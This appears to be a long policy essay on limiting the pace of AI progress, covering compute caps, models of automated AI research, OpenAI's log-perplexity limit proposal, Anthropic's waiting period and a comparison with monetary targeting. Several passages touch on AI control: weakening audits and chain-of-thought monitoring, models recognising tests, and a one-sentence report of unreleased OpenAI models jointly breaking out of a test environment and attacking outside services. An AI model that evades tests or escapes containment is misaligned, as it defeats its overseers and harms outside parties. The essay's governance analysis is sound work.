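A cap could also change the kind of methods researchers look for. If recent progress came mainly from methods that work best at large scale, progress should slow when training runs stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a formula in which capability equals compute multiplied by either efficiency or compute, whichever is smaller. If compute stands still, better algorithms eventually add nothing. But researchers may have developed methods that depend on scale because compute was growing. Under a lasting cap they would have reason to get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do. Lucas's warning therefore applies to an efficiency trend estimated while compute was growing, which may not survive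 a policy that stops the growth.

### AI systems as researchers

A cap would do less to slow efficiency gains if AI systems took over the research. Better software lets the same chips run more or smarter AI researchers, which then find further improvements. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulate this loop in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They model a company whose AI has fully automated its research and whose compute stays fixed.

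Their main parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of software comes sooner than the one before. If r is below 1, each takes longer. They reach their estimate in steps:

- Data on computer vision from Epoch AI give a starting value of 1.4.
- More efficient training also makes models more capable, which doubles r to 2.8.
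- Gains after pretraining raise it to 4.
- Experimental compute would no longer grow, which lowers it to 3.
- Some past gains came from ever larger hardware, which lowers it to 1.7.
- Improvements will be harder to find by 2030, which lowers it to 1.2.

The median is 1.2 and the range is 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first. The adjustments almost triple the starting value and then cut it by more than two-thirds, so a modest change in any of them could move the median below 1. The reduction for hardware depends on which score is used. OpenAI measured the compute needed to reach one fixed level of image recognition and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, while Epoch's method gave 9 months.

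Most of the acceleration in their simulation happens at the moment of automation. They assume automation makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. At the median speedup, software that had doubled every three months would double about every eleven days. At the median r, each later doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before, and progress slows as software approaches its limits.

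They give a probability of about 60% that software alone would deliver more than three years of AI progress within one year. At the recent pace of about 1 OOM a year, three years of progress is about 3 OOM of effective compute. A regulator with a target of 0.6 OOM a year would have to cut compute by 2.4 OOM, to about one 250th of its former level. Cutting total compute that much would also shut down most of the AI systems doing the research, along with their experiments, so it might well stop the acceleration. Cutting only the size of training runs would leave those systems running.

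Critics of such forecasts say that compute would hold progress back however many AI researchers a company had, because someone still has to run the experiments. Davidson examines this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He uses a standard economic formula for combining two inputs:

pace of progress = [½ × compute^ρ + ½ × research labour^ρ]^(1/ρ)

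Today's compute, labour and pace are each set to 1. The parameter ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative and compute is fixed, the pace has a ceiling no matter how much labour is added. With ρ = −0.4, a value that a writer at Epoch AI took from American manufacturing, the ceiling is about six times today's pace. With ρ = −0.2 it is 32 times today's pace, and with ρ = 0 there is no ceiling.

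Davidson thinks manufacturing is a poor guide. Economists estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas automation could multiply research labour by thousands. Their data also cover increases in the number of workers, not in how clever or fast they are. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips. A critic may answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world's chips could run fell over the past decade, yet progress did not slow.

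That reply is weaker under a cap, because the total compute available for experiments grew throughout the decade. Davidson expects ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0. He estimates a 10–40% chance that effective compute rises by at least five orders of magnitude within a year without more hardware.

The regulator's formula would fail even with a strong bottleneck. If efficiency now grows by 0.5 OOM a year, a bottleneck that capped growth at six times that pace would still allow 3 OOM a year, five times the target.

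### Whether the feedback sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues asked in September 2026 whether the loop was already strong enough to accelerate without any growth in staff or compute. They multiply three quantities and check whether the product exceeds 1:

- the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, which they take to be 1 because each roughly triples every year
- the rise in research effort for each extra ECI point
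- the rise in the ECI for each unit of efficiency, measured in natural logarithms, which is about 6.5

The product passes 1 if one more ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the product to pass 1, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. They think the survey figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the feedback does not yet sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

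The conclusion depends on how fast efficiency grows. If it grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still triples, the first quantity is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, in a note for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Other evidence is mixed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In an experiment by METR, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements early, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' curve of gains against spending comes from a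 single run.

Feedback can disrupt the cap even when it is well short of sustaining itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, with 9% a point, the product is about 0.56, so each gain in efficiency leads to a further gain 0.56 times as large, and the total comes to about 2.3 times the original gain. A cut in training compute also feeds back, because it makes AI researchers less capable, which slows efficiency gains further. A regulator would therefore misjudge the effect of its cuts unless it knew the strength of the loop. That depends on how much research effort rises with AI capability, which Cunningham and colleagues call the hardest of the three quantities to measure.

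In a 2025 METR survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, gave 8%. If efficiency growth tripled from 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a year and the regulator reviewed the cap yearly, effective compute would end the first year at ten times the intended level. With quarterly reviews, the overshoot would be about 1.8-fold, provided testers could measure efficiency within three months.

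## Limits on prediction error and on the time between models

A regulator who caps effective compute has to estimate algorithmic efficiency, and a wrong estimate can let growth far exceed the target. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each proposed a limit that does not depend on counting compute. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits to how well their models predict text. Amodei suggested that a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor.

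### Log-perplexity

To measure log-perplexity, a developer runs a model on text kept out of its training data and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20%. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, and their average is 0.80. A model that gave every correct token 100% would score 0. Perplexity is e raised to the average, about 2.2 here, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

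On 22 November Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models (models that have had pretraining but no further training) on a sample of the company's own code. The middle column of the table converts each value into the probability the model typically gave the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What Pachocki links to it |
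|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation and the first ChatGPT |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | 45% or more | Major gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown, but he expects further transformative abilities |

The differences look small, probably because much of any program is easy to predict and the gains come from the few hard tokens. Pachocki stresses that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, said that nobody on Earth had predicted this.

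### A first limit, with others to follow

Pachocki wants developers to commit to a common limit, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI systems reaches a concrete milestone, and then move on to the next limit. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects current methods of auditing models to work less well at 0.68–0.70, and models to notice more often that someone is testing them.

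The first limit therefore caps a base model's level of performance, but not how fast developers may reach that level. Pachocki hopes that successive limits will pace development, but he gives no value for the first one and no timetable for the rest.

The effect on speed would depend on how far away developers set the limit and how long they took to meet the condition for passing it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the values on OpenAI's chart, leaving out an internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If the best model had a log-perplexity of 0.76 and the limit were 0.70, developers would reach the limit in less than five months at the recent pace and in almost three years at the earlier pace. The limit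 would slow nobody until then, but would afterwards stop progress in pretraining completely until developers met the condition. If they did so within a month, they could approach the next limit as fast as before.

Pachocki attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part of it to AI systems doing the research. But he says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when the model at 0.76 suddenly began to solve them. Pachocki thinks pretraining research could change as abruptly, perhaps in 2027, and that safety work would probably not keep up.

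### What the measure captures

With a limit on log-perplexity, the regulator doesn't need to estimate the efficiency of pretraining, which is one of the hardest parts of a cap on effective compute. If a developer finds a way to reach the same log-perplexity with a third of the compute and uses the saved compute for a larger run, the model predicts better and comes closer to the limit. Better training data has the same effect, even though it adds nothing to a count of FLOP. Central banks made a similar choice when they decided to target inflation directly, but log-perplexity, unlike inflation, doesn't matter for its own sake.

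Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions to the proposal in his newsletter, thezvi, including one from a METR employee speaking in a personal capacity. The employee thought perplexity was a much better basis for limits than compute alone, though perhaps not exactly the right one, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of compute. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural metric for limits.

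### GPT-4 and GPT-5.2

The relation between a base model's log-perplexity and the finished model's abilities can drift, just as the velocity of money did. On Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart, and GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 are also close. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

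Suppose developers had agreed in the spring of 2023 not to train a base model clearly better than GPT-4's base model. OpenAI could have kept the agreement for almost three years and still released GPT-5.2, which was far more capable than GPT-4. The agreement would have ruled out GPT-4.5, which was a better predictor than GPT-5.2 but a weaker finished model.

Pachocki admits that reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its log-perplexity, and he suggests combining log-perplexity with other measures. A limit on log-perplexity would need them, because developers who reached the limit would have a strong incentive to shift effort to post-training, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

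Mowshowitz sees pretraining improving again in 2026, from GPT-5.3 onward, with a very large gain between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 and a further gap to a model that OpenAI has not released. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the chart as rare evidence from inside a closed lab that larger or better pretraining still helps. The estimated capability gain for each 0.01 fall in prediction error would be very large for 2023–2025, because the finished models improved while the base models hardly changed, and much lower for 2026.

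Mowshowitz also doubts that the fall to 0.76 caused the breakthrough in mathematics. OpenAI was improving its models in other ways at the same time, so a correlation is unsurprising. A better test would compare base models of different quality after identical post-training. OpenAI may have such results, but the published chart cannot establish the cause.

### Doubts about the chart

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about how AI progress depends on compute, suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. A few unusual files can shift the average of a small sample, although every model was tested on the same files.

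A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could also distort the comparison. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has about twice as many tokens to choose from, so it tends to split the same text into fewer, longer pieces. Suppose the negative logarithms for a passage add up to 250 with either tokenizer. If the old one splits the passage into 275 tokens and the new one into 260, log-perplexity rises from 0.91 to 0.96, even though the model predicts the passage equally well.

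An uncorrected change of this kind would make progress after GPT-4 look slower than it was. It could explain part of the flat stretch that Mowshowitz describes, and GPT-5.2's base model might then be better than it appears. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026 if OpenAI kept the same tokenizer throughout that year.

Differences between developers are harder to remove than differences within one company. Pachocki acknowledges that they train on different mixtures of data and test on different texts. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's own test set, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokenizer. It scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the shared test set a special case and suggested that developers might report bits per byte instead. This measure divides by the length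 of the text in bytes, a unit of computer storage, so the choice of tokenizer no longer matters. In the example, if the passage is 1,000 bytes long, both versions give

250 ÷ (1,000 × ln 2) = 0.36 bits per byte

Developers would still have to agree on the text. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether rivals, including Anthropic and companies that publish their models' parameters, would accept a shared cap. Mowshowitz urged Anthropic to publish its figures, but thought it might have to wait until 14 December because the company had just sold shares to the public, and securities law restricts what a company may disclose in the following weeks.

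Like a limit on benchmark scores, a limit on prediction error would give developers a reason to make their models look less capable than they are. A developer close to the limit could leave the kind of text the regulator tests on, such as code, out of pretraining and train the model on it afterwards. Testing on many kinds of text would make this harder, but the regulator would have to decide how much weight to give each kind, as it would with the tests in a basket of benchmarks. Pachocki himself says that code is a poor guide to the abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on.

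### The unknown floor

Even an ideal model could not predict every token, because some choices in a text are arbitrary. A programmer may name a variable "total" or "sum" for no reason that anyone could infer. The lowest possible log-perplexity is therefore above zero, but nobody knows its value. Pachocki expects measured progress to slow as models approach this minimum, with each small gain corresponding to a larger increase in intelligence.

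Suppose the floor for OpenAI's test data is 0.60. GPT-3.5 was then 0.39 above the floor, so a fall of 0.06 would have removed 15% of its avoidable error. For a model at 0.76, the same fall removes 38%. If the floor is 0.40, the figures are 10% and 17%. A rule that let log-perplexity fall by the same amount every year would therefore become looser as models improved, and the regulator could not calculate by how much without knowing the floor. Benchmark scores have the same problem as they approach their maximum.

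Pachocki also concedes that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about, so a regulator would still have to test models for dangerous abilities.

### Evolving limits

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, broadened the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how much more capable than people superintelligence may become. They argue that even a system with exactly the right values could slip out of human control if people no longer understood it. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Log-perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", would help set the thresholds, alongside other evaluations. They say the conditions for passing the first threshold should concern monitorability, or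 whether people can still follow what a model is doing.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI does not say in the essay where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. The plan relies on an agreement among companies and gives governments no specific role. In a post reproduced by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

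In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), the Canadian writer on education technology Stephen Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description if each company judges its own safeguards, but too harsh if someone independent judges them and can refuse, because a limit with a demanding condition could then hold for years.

Altman and Brockman would also raise the limits as human abilities grow. This condition is weaker, because people become more capable partly by using AI. If a regulator measured what people can do with AI tools, each generation of models would raise the limits for the next. The limits would then move with the quantity they were supposed to restrain, much as a money target did when officials restarted it from the latest level of the money supply.

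Mowshowitz reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, believes that keeping control of AI will require a cap on the rate of progress but does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

### Amodei's waiting period

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that improvements in capability should slow enough for work on preventing risks to keep up. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation based on risk assessments, mandatory testing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier. He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he believes developers can build it safely.

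The speed limit would be a waiting period. After training a model with "significantly greater capabilities", a developer could not use it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models for 60 to 90 days. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially. Developers could still use the model for safety work during the wait, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains.

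Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on its successors. It also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. Amodei describes these measures as experiments.

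### What a wait costs a developer

Researchers don't stop working during the waiting period. They go on with the previous model, so the developer loses only the extra speed that the new one would have given them:

days lost = waiting period × (1 − speed with the old model ÷ speed with the new model)

If the new model makes research 10% faster than the old one, a 90-day wait sets research back about 8 days. If it makes research twice as fast, the setback is 45 days, and if ten times as fast, 81 days. The rule therefore slows research little while each new model is only a slightly better assistant, and more as AI takes over the research. The setback from any one model is never longer than the waiting period.

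The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That figure includes help from older models. Even if all of the speedup came from the newest model, a 14-day wait would delay Anthropic's progress by about seven days.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated the effect over a longer period in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. The table gives his median delays to two milestones, AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

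| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The total delay is roughly one waiting period by the first milestone and two by the second. Lifland says these medians are very uncertain, and they come from a model of a process nobody has observed. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining alone postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the later run can use what the researchers have learned.

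### Larger steps at the same interval

Amodei's waiting period limits how soon one model can contribute to the next, but not how much better the next one may be. Suppose a developer needs its newest model to make the next one, and 90 days of waiting plus a month of work allow three models a year. Suppose also that each step is 26% larger than the one before, because better models are better researchers. The table gives the size of each step in orders of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute.

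| Year | Three steps (OOM) | Total (OOM) | Growth of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26, 0.33, 0.41 | 1 | 10× |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.66, 0.83 | 2 | 100× |
| 3 | 1.04, 1.31, 1.65 | 4 | 10,000× |

The developer obeys the rule every time, yet the growth rate doubles each year. The last step is a 45-fold increase, which is more than the total increase over the first year. Evaluators would have the same 90 days to study that model as they had for the first, although the change from its predecessor would be much larger.

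The rule's effect would also depend on what counts as a new model. If the rule applied only to models with significantly greater capabilities, a developer could avoid waiting by making many improvements that each fell just short of that threshold. If it applied to every improvement, a developer could combine several and wait only once, which could encourage the larger jumps that are hardest for evaluators to assess.

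To limit the rate of progress, a regulator would need to restrict the size of steps as well as the time between them. For example, it could require at least 90 days between models and cap each base model's improvement over its predecessor at 0.03 in log-perplexity. Four steps a year would then allow a fall of up to 0.12, a little below the recent pace of 0.156 and more than five times the earlier pace. The limit on size would still not cover progress through post-training.

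Amodei deals with size through a separate principle, which would let the government block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a cap on compute and would let a qualified agency set the thresholds. He welcomed OpenAI's perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure, but wants thresholds backed by law rather than by an agreement among companies.

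Lifland supports giving the government this power but would not rely on it. He thinks disputed judgments about risk are unavoidable with the current science, and he prefers caps on the compute that companies use for AI research. He also wants a much longer slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement.

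### Checking the wait

Other objections concern enforcement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see when it starts. The article accepts that a delay probably happened, because the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share-sale prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The 14-day rule is harder to check because Anthropic decides which uses of a new model count as capability research and which count as exempt safety work.

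Embedded evaluators, whom Amodei would require at every frontier company, could inspect the records. But Mowshowitz reports that the companies, partly to protect trade secrets, have not given them the full employee-like access they promised. He also doubts that risk reports or audits would restrain a company determined to satisfy only their wording. Even an evaluator with complete access would face difficult cases, such as a tool that helps staff find out why a model misbehaved during training but may also help them fix a failing run sooner, and so speed up the next model.

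## Where the comparison between money and compute holds and fails

The monetary record can serve as an argument against rate limits on AI compute. The argument has four premises:

1. Officials limit a quantity that they can measure in place of the goal they care about.
2. The link between the two drifts.
3. The limit itself causes part of the drift.
4. Officials measure the drift too late to correct for it.

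Most central banks that targeted money growth gave up their targets, so a cap on training compute should fail too. Nobody appears to have published this comparison, so no critic has tested it. The closest works use other precedents or discuss other policies. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a legal article on rules that rely on proxies, takes its cases from export controls, copyright law and arms treaties. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, applies Goodhart's point about monetary policy to tests of AI models, but not to limits on growth. CSIS's *The Greenspan Lesson for the AI Race* is about interest rates, which its author fears could slow AI investment.

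### A stand-in for the goal

Supporters of limits accept that compute is a stand-in. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from the summer of 2026, suggests that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. It calls this and similar limits "imperfect proxies" for the aim of lowering risk.

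Most workable rules forbid some safe behavior and permit some dangerous behavior. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour does both, but drivers and police know what it requires, which they wouldn't if the law only told people to drive safely. *Training Compute Thresholds* makes a similar case for compute, arguing that it correlates with capability and risk, that regulators can count it early in a model's life, and that outsiders can verify the count.

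The alternative is to target the goal itself. Back of Mind's *goodhart as epistemologist* points out that a thermostat both measures and controls a room's temperature, and the temperature remains a good measure. Goodhart's warning was about controlling something related to the goal, and central banks that target inflation avoid that problem. AI Futures Project wants to do the same for AI. Independent assessors with an employee's access to each company would estimate the risk that company creates, and the government would set a ceiling on that risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

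No statistical office could publish that number, because it would consist of the assessors' judgement. The AI Futures Project concedes that companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and that a malicious government could use the system against a company it disliked. A compute limit would apply equally to all the leading companies. Simons and Friedman had the same disagreement over whether a rule should target the price level or the money stock, but Simons had a price index to use.

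The premise doesn't apply to every use of compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a threshold as "a filter and a trigger" for closer scrutiny. If the link between compute and risk drifts, regulators will examine some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, but they will still use other evidence to judge the models they examine. Under a rate limit, the FLOP count is itself the restraint, so drift does more damage.

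### The size of the drift

Drift is much faster in computing than it ever was in money. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of any computer that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers improved, the government raised the threshold six times, to 85,000 million by the end of 2000, so it roughly doubled each year on average. By then buyers abroad could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, but the government kept using that measure for export controls until 2006.

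The uses of AI compute are also changing. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- or fivefold a year. Reasoning training for o1-high, an early OpenAI reasoning model, probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. From 10%, one tenfold increase would make the two equal. Reasoning training has also produced more capability per FLOP than pretraining, so their combined total becomes a poorer guide to capability as reasoning training's share grows.

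Even fast drift in efficiency would be harmless if it were steady, because a regulator could allow for it once, as Friedman did for falling velocity. A regulator can also predict the direction of change more easily for efficiency than for velocity, because researchers rarely forget a better method.

A steady trend is weak evidence that the trend will continue. M1 velocity rose for thirty years before it reversed, and the efficiency estimates cover little more than a decade. OpenAI's log-perplexity figures already suggest that pretraining progress became several times faster in 2026. If so, a regulator who had built the earlier rate into a compute limit would have corrected in the right direction but by far too little.

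### How much of the drift the limit causes

People who face a limit look for something just outside its definition. British bankers did this with bank bills under the corset. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold them there as the A800 and H800.

Some people want a limit on AI partly because it would push developers to use compute more efficiently. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, complain that developers neglect efficiency because using more resources is a simpler way to improve performance. They propose a cap-and-trade scheme that would reward efficiency, to help smaller laboratories and the environment. If it worked, developers would get more capability from each FLOP. That would help a university with few chips, but it would undermine a regulator's attempt to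 slow capability by capping compute.

However, developers already have reason to save compute. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* contrasts them with banks under the Dodd-Frank Act, the American law that regulates large banks more strictly than small ones. Banks still want to grow despite the stricter rules, while AI companies like to cut their spending on compute with or without a rule. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 when no cap was in force, which fits this account.

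A binding cap would strengthen the incentive to find methods that save compute. In simple economic terms, a developer without a cap buys compute until the last dollar spent earns about a dollar. If a cap stops it when another dollar of compute would earn three, a method that saves a dollar's worth of compute is worth three dollars, so the developer should put more researchers on finding such methods.

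A compute cap that covered experiments might slow efficiency gains, as Whitfill and colleagues' model implies, whereas the corset did nothing to reduce bankers' ability to invent substitutes. A cap on only the largest training runs would probably speed up efficiency gains. Friedman and Kuttner thought the Fed's use of money targets was a lesser cause of the breakdown in the link between money and the American economy, so the premise that control causes the breakdown was only partly true of money as well.

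The comparison is most convincing for limits based on tests. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* gives the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. An AI model can sometimes recognise a test even if no one built it to.

### How late the warning comes

Statistics tend to miss changes in how an economy works. In the early 1990s American productivity growth averaged barely 1.5% a year, and most economists thought inflation would rise if unemployment fell below about 6%. Alan Greenspan saw computers spreading widely and suspected the figures were wrong. As CSIS recounts, he raised interest rates slowly, unemployment eventually fell to 3.9%, and measured productivity growth reached 4.2% by 1999. An official with good judgement can therefore notice a change before the data confirm it. But this is one success, and an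 official bound by a rule cannot act on a hunch.

A regulator of AI could in principle learn of drift sooner than a central bank. The developer has the compute records and test results soon after a training run ends, while national accounts take months to compile and years to revise. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, notes that much of the best information about AI progress stays inside the companies. The regulator's delay therefore comes partly from a lack of access, which a government can change by law.

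Governments can also act quickly once they see a problem. The Commerce Department took a year to respond to Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips, but then waived the usual 30-day wait and put a new rule into force within a week of announcing it.

Each month of delay in noticing a change in trend causes a larger error with compute than with money. Trend growth in M1 velocity changed by about 5.5 percentage points a year in the early 1980s, so a Fed that noticed a quarter late would have misjudged spending by about 1.4%. If efficiency grows 0.3 orders of magnitude a year faster than expected, a regulator who notices a quarter late will have misjudged effective compute by 19%.

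The four premises therefore make a good case against a fixed cap on raw compute. The case against an adjusted cap depends mostly on the length of the delay, which can't be determined from monetary history because no central bank had inspectors inside the banks reading each new product's design.

### Differences that matter

A fixed money rule would have been too tight when M1 velocity fell in the 1980s and would have caused a slump, whereas a fixed compute cap becomes too loose as efficiency rises, leaving the world roughly where it would have been without one. A failing cap therefore does less harm of its own than a failing money rule. It may also survive longer, because bankrupt companies and unemployed voters demand a change after a slump, while few people notice that a cap has stopped binding. The best monetary precedents for compute are cases of rising velocity, such as Canada's M1 and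 the missing money of the 1970s.

Central banks also get monthly inflation figures to measure progress toward their goal, but nobody publishes a monthly index of dangerous AI capability. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, write that companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. In July 2026, OpenAI failed to control several instances of its unreleased models, which worked together to break out of a test environment and attack outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

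AI also has the advantage of faster feedback. Friedman estimated that money takes about two years to affect inflation, whereas evaluators can test a model as soon as its training ends. The abilities discovered late will be those that nobody thought to test for, or that appear only when many copies of a model work together.

Mistakes in monetary policy are usually reversible. Millions of Americans lost their jobs in the recession of 1982, and some never recovered their earnings, but the Fed could cut interest rates and the economy grew again. But nobody can recall a model's parameters once thieves have copied them, or a virus once it spreads. AI Futures Project argues that assessments of AI risk have to look forward, since learning from a single failure may not be possible. Central banks tried one monetary aggregate after another for fifteen years or more before adopting inflation targets,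 and a regulator of AI may not have that many attempts.

A regulator also has weaker control over AI compute than a central bank has over money. A central bank supplies base money, though it can only influence the wider money stock, and as Broadbent puts it, "Influence is not control". An AI regulator supplies no compute and has to restrain companies that compete with one another, so its position is closer to the Bank of England's under the corset than to that of the central bank Friedman had in mind. It does have an advantage over the Bank, because a large data centre is much harder to hide than a bank bill.

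A central bank can control inflation without its neighbours' cooperation. Once the mark floated, Germany could have lower inflation than the United States. A country that caps compute alone, however, loses ground to those that don't. AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China in raw capability by roughly four to eight months. If American companies stopped development completely, it estimates that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up, because much of their progress comes from distilling American models and using methods that Americans discovered. It concludes that an American slowdown would slow China as well, but a cap by one country could gain a year at most.

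A central bank can miss a money-growth target by letting money grow too slowly or too fast, so it needs a good forecast of velocity. A developer breaks a compute cap only by going over it, so the regulator just needs a figure that efficiency growth is unlikely to exceed, which is easier to supply than an accurate forecast.

### Poole on what to control

Economists have worked out what a policymaker should do when the link to the goal is uncertain. In 1970 the American economist William Poole asked whether a central bank should hold the money stock or the interest rate steady when it can't see today's disturbances. In a simple version of his model,

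spending = u − r

money demand = spending − r + v

where r is the interest rate, u is a surprise in people's willingness to spend and v is a surprise in the amount of money they want to hold. If the bank holds r steady, spending moves one for one with u. If it holds money steady, the two equations give

spending = (u − v) ÷ 2

A spending boom now raises the demand for money, which pushes up interest rates and halves the boom. But unexpected changes in money demand also disturb spending.

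The better policy depends on the size of the surprises. If u is typically 2% and v 1%, and the two are unrelated, spending typically misses its target by 2% under a steady interest rate and by 1.1% under a steady money stock. If financial change raises v to 5%, the miss under a steady money stock grows to 2.7%, and a steady interest rate becomes the better choice. Broadbent makes the same point about later episodes. If people want more money and the central bank refuses to supply it, policy tightens even though no one decided to tighten it.

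The price of compute is the nearest counterpart to the interest rate, and a government can raise it with a tax. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a hard cap on the compute a company uses for research, a progressive tax below the cap, and a separate cap on single training runs as a backstop. The caps are for dangers that could appear suddenly, and the tax is for harms that rise smoothly with capability.

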